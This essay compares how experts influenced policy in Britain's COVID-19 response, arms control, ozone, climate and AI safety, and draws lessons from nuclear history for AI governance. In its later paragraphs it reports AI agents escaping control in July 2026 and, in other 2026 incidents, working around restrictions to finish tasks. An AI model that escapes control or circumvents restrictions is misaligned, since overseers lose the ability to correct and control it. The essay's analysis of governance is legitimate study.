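The expert advice behind Britain's response to COVID-19 is unusually well documented, because the government published its advisers' minutes and a public inquiry later questioned the people involved. The advice came mainly through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), led by the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, and the chief medical officer for England, Chris Whitty. SAGE drew on separate groups of modellers and behavioural scientists.

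In March 2020 ministers largely followed SAGE's advice, even as it changed. SAGE's minutes for 13 March record a unanimous view that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. Members also acknowledged that the epidemic might be further advanced than they had thought. Three days later Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published estimates that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die without any measures, and about 250,000 under the milder measures being discussed. SAGE now wanted stronger measures as soon as possible, and Boris Johnson, the prime minister, ordered a lockdown on 23 March.

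Ministers and their advisers disagreed in the autumn. On 21 September SAGE gave ministers a shortlist of five measures to stop a new rise in cases, starting with a short lockdown called a "circuit breaker". The evening before, Johnson had heard from John Edmunds, a SAGE modeller who wanted tougher action, and from a small group of outside scientists, including Sunetra Gupta and Carl Heneghan of Oxford, who opposed another lockdown. Johnson took up SAGE's proposal to ask people to work from home, and also closed pubs at ten in the evening, which was not on the list. Cases kept rising, and on 31 October he announced a four-week lockdown.

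This disagreement was partly scientific, since Gupta thought more people were already immune than SAGE believed. It was also about how much economic and social damage to accept to prevent a given number of deaths, a value judgement that epidemiologists could not make for ministers. Economic advice came from the Treasury under Rishi Sunak, not from SAGE, and the Treasury had launched a scheme to subsidise restaurant meals that August without consulting the chief scientific advisers. Sunak told The Spectator in 2022 that the government should not have given scientists so much power, but less than a year later, as prime minister, he was hiring AI safety researchers.

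In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry described the government's response as "too little, too late". Using modelling, it estimated that locking down one week earlier in March 2020 would have reduced deaths in England in the first wave by about 23,000. The advisers share responsibility for that week's delay, because their agreed position on 13 March did not call for a lockdown. Ministers were much more clearly responsible in the autumn.

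Health advice has also lost official support in the United States. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines, and in January 2026 the country completed its withdrawal from the World Health Organization. A formal advisory body lets experts advise the government regularly, but a hostile minister can replace them without abolishing the body.

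### Six points of comparison

| | Arms control | Ozone | Climate | COVID-19 in Britain | AI safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement among experts | Factions with a shared aim | Shifting until 1988, then strong | Very strong on causes | Strong at times, but it changed | Broad on testing, divided on pausing and loss of control |
| Measurability of the harm | None, though people could count weapons | Good, from 1985 | Good, but the worst effects are slow | Very good, within weeks | Incidents and tests, but no measure of catastrophic risk |
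| Distance from the regulated industry | Close to the military | Mostly independent | Mostly independent | Independent | Many work for the companies |
| Formal advisory channel | White House advisers and a new agency | UN meetings and scientific panels | The IPCC | SAGE | Some national institutes, an international report and a UN panel |
| Cost to powerful interests | Moderate | Low, with gains for large producers | Very high | Very high, but expected to be brief | Low for testing, high for holding back a model |
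| Time from warning to rule | About 12 years | 13 years | 9 years to Kyoto | 2 months | Under 3 years, or 11 |

The last row depends heavily on which event we count from. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning about ozone but only two years after the discovery of the ozone hole, and the United States had banned most CFC aerosols by 1978. California's AI law took effect less than three years after the extinction statement of May 2023. But Belfield dates an earlier open letter on safe and beneficial AI, which more than 8,000 people signed, to January 2015, 11 years before the law took effect. AI safety researchers look unusually quick only if we ignore the years when few officials were listening. The Montreal Protocol was also stricter, since it made companies stop making a product, while California's law mostly makes them publish documents.

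Agreement among experts does little to explain their influence on governments. The arms controllers succeeded despite being split into factions, while the climate scientists' consensus did not bring the United States into Kyoto. SAGE's unanimity on 13 March lasted three days. AI safety researchers can probably influence governments without resolving their dispute over a pause, but they need a specific proposal that all their factions can accept, as the arms controllers had. So far that proposal has been testing and disclosure.

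The visibility of the harm explains more. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments imposed the most expensive peacetime measures in memory once they could count the deaths each day. Measurement alone was not enough for climate policy, because the damage builds up over decades. Nuclear war was impossible to measure, but people had seen photographs of Hiroshima and didn't need a model to believe that the bombs worked. AI safety researchers have no equivalent evidence of harm from loss of control. Belfield noted in 2020 that campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons had a similar problem, because they had no figures on harm to civilians and would not get any until armies used the weapons. In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents gave safety researchers their first widely known example of loss of control, but the agents apparently hurt nobody.

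Independence from industry matters because outsiders must be able to check what insiders report. McFarland worked for DuPont, but scientists with no ties to the company could fly an aircraft into the Antarctic stratosphere and measure the chlorine themselves. An emissions expert told Carbon Brief that independent groups could "get pretty close" to America's carbon dioxide figures without its government's help, at least as long as the US government keeps publishing energy data. AI evaluators, however, can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them, and a request from the White House was enough to interrupt the British institute's access in September 2026. An American withdrawal would therefore hurt international AI science more than it has hurt the IPCC, even if every American researcher stayed involved.

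Maxwell and Briscoe call the alliance between DuPont and environmentalists in the ozone case a coalition of "the green and the greedy", and advise campaigners to look for companies that would profit from a rule. Anthropic is comparable to DuPont in that it has supported several AI bills and aroused suspicion. European chemical firms suspected that DuPont had changed sides because it had secretly found a substitute. The analogy fails because DuPont had something else to sell. It could replace CFCs with a more expensive product that kept food just as cold. An AI company that holds back its most capable model has nothing else to sell that does the same work, unless safety research produces an equally capable model that is easier to control.

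There are too few cases to separate the effect of cost from that of visibility or speed. Two of the cases are famous because the experts won, and Löblová found the same bias toward successes in earlier research.

### What AI scholars take from nuclear history

People who work on AI safety have studied these precedents. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a course reading, covers nuclear arms control, environmental treaties and how armies adopted electricity. Maas (2019) offers the most developed comparison. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, he draws three lessons from nuclear weapons but warns of key differences. He wrote about military AI, so applying his lessons to commercial models goes further than he did.

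His first lesson is that governments can slow the spread of a weapon by backing a norm against it with institutions. The nuclear norm depends on materials that inspectors can weigh, whereas an AI model is a file, and nobody can recall every copy once its developer publishes the weights. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, but developers need fewer of them each year to reach a given capability. AI norms have also had little institutional support, as the later summits showed.

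*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives a more general account of when such norms hold. Governments must find arms control desirable, which depends on how they weigh a weapon's military value against its horror or destabilising effects. It must also be feasible, which depends partly on whether governments can be clear about what they are giving up. Most countries have renounced chemical weapons, which are horrible but of limited use to a strong army, while the nuclear powers have kept weapons that are at least as horrible but far more valuable. On this account, AI is a poor candidate for a ban. The paper compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which have countless civilian uses. This is a strong argument against banning AI in general, but a much weaker one against a narrow rule, such as one forbidding a system to copy itself without approval.

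Maas's second lesson is that organised epistemic communities can bring about arms control, and Adler's history supports this. Belfield reports that some scholars doubted whether experts on military AI were coherent enough to repeat what the ABM community did. Adler describes factions within that community too, which suggests that the worry is overstated. Two other differences are more serious. The American and Soviet governments owned every weapon that the ABM Treaty covered, so once their leaders were convinced, they could order their armed forces to comply. Today private companies own the most capable AI models, and they can lobby against a rule or delay it in court. The treaty, which Pugwash helped to prepare, was also easy to verify, because missile defences needed enormous radars that satellites could photograph. Satellite images can show where a data centre is but not what is being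 trained inside it. The dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists therefore face a harder verification problem than Pugwash did, although they resemble it in form.

The third lesson draws on sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system whose parts affect one another quickly, small faults will sometimes combine in ways no designer foresaw, and an operator will not understand what is happening in time to stop it. Maas concludes that promises of "meaningful human control" over military AI are largely inadequate. This lesson carries over best to civilian AI, since a person nominally supervising thousands of fast-moving agents is in much the same position as an operator facing a panel of alarms.

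But Perrow developed the theory from machines such as nuclear reactors, which do not try to get around their operators. In some of the AI incidents of 2026, agents worked around a restriction to finish a task. Engineers can make an ordinary accident less likely by simplifying the system and slowing it down. If the system searches for gaps in its controls, they also need to know what it is trying to do, and nuclear history offers little help with that.
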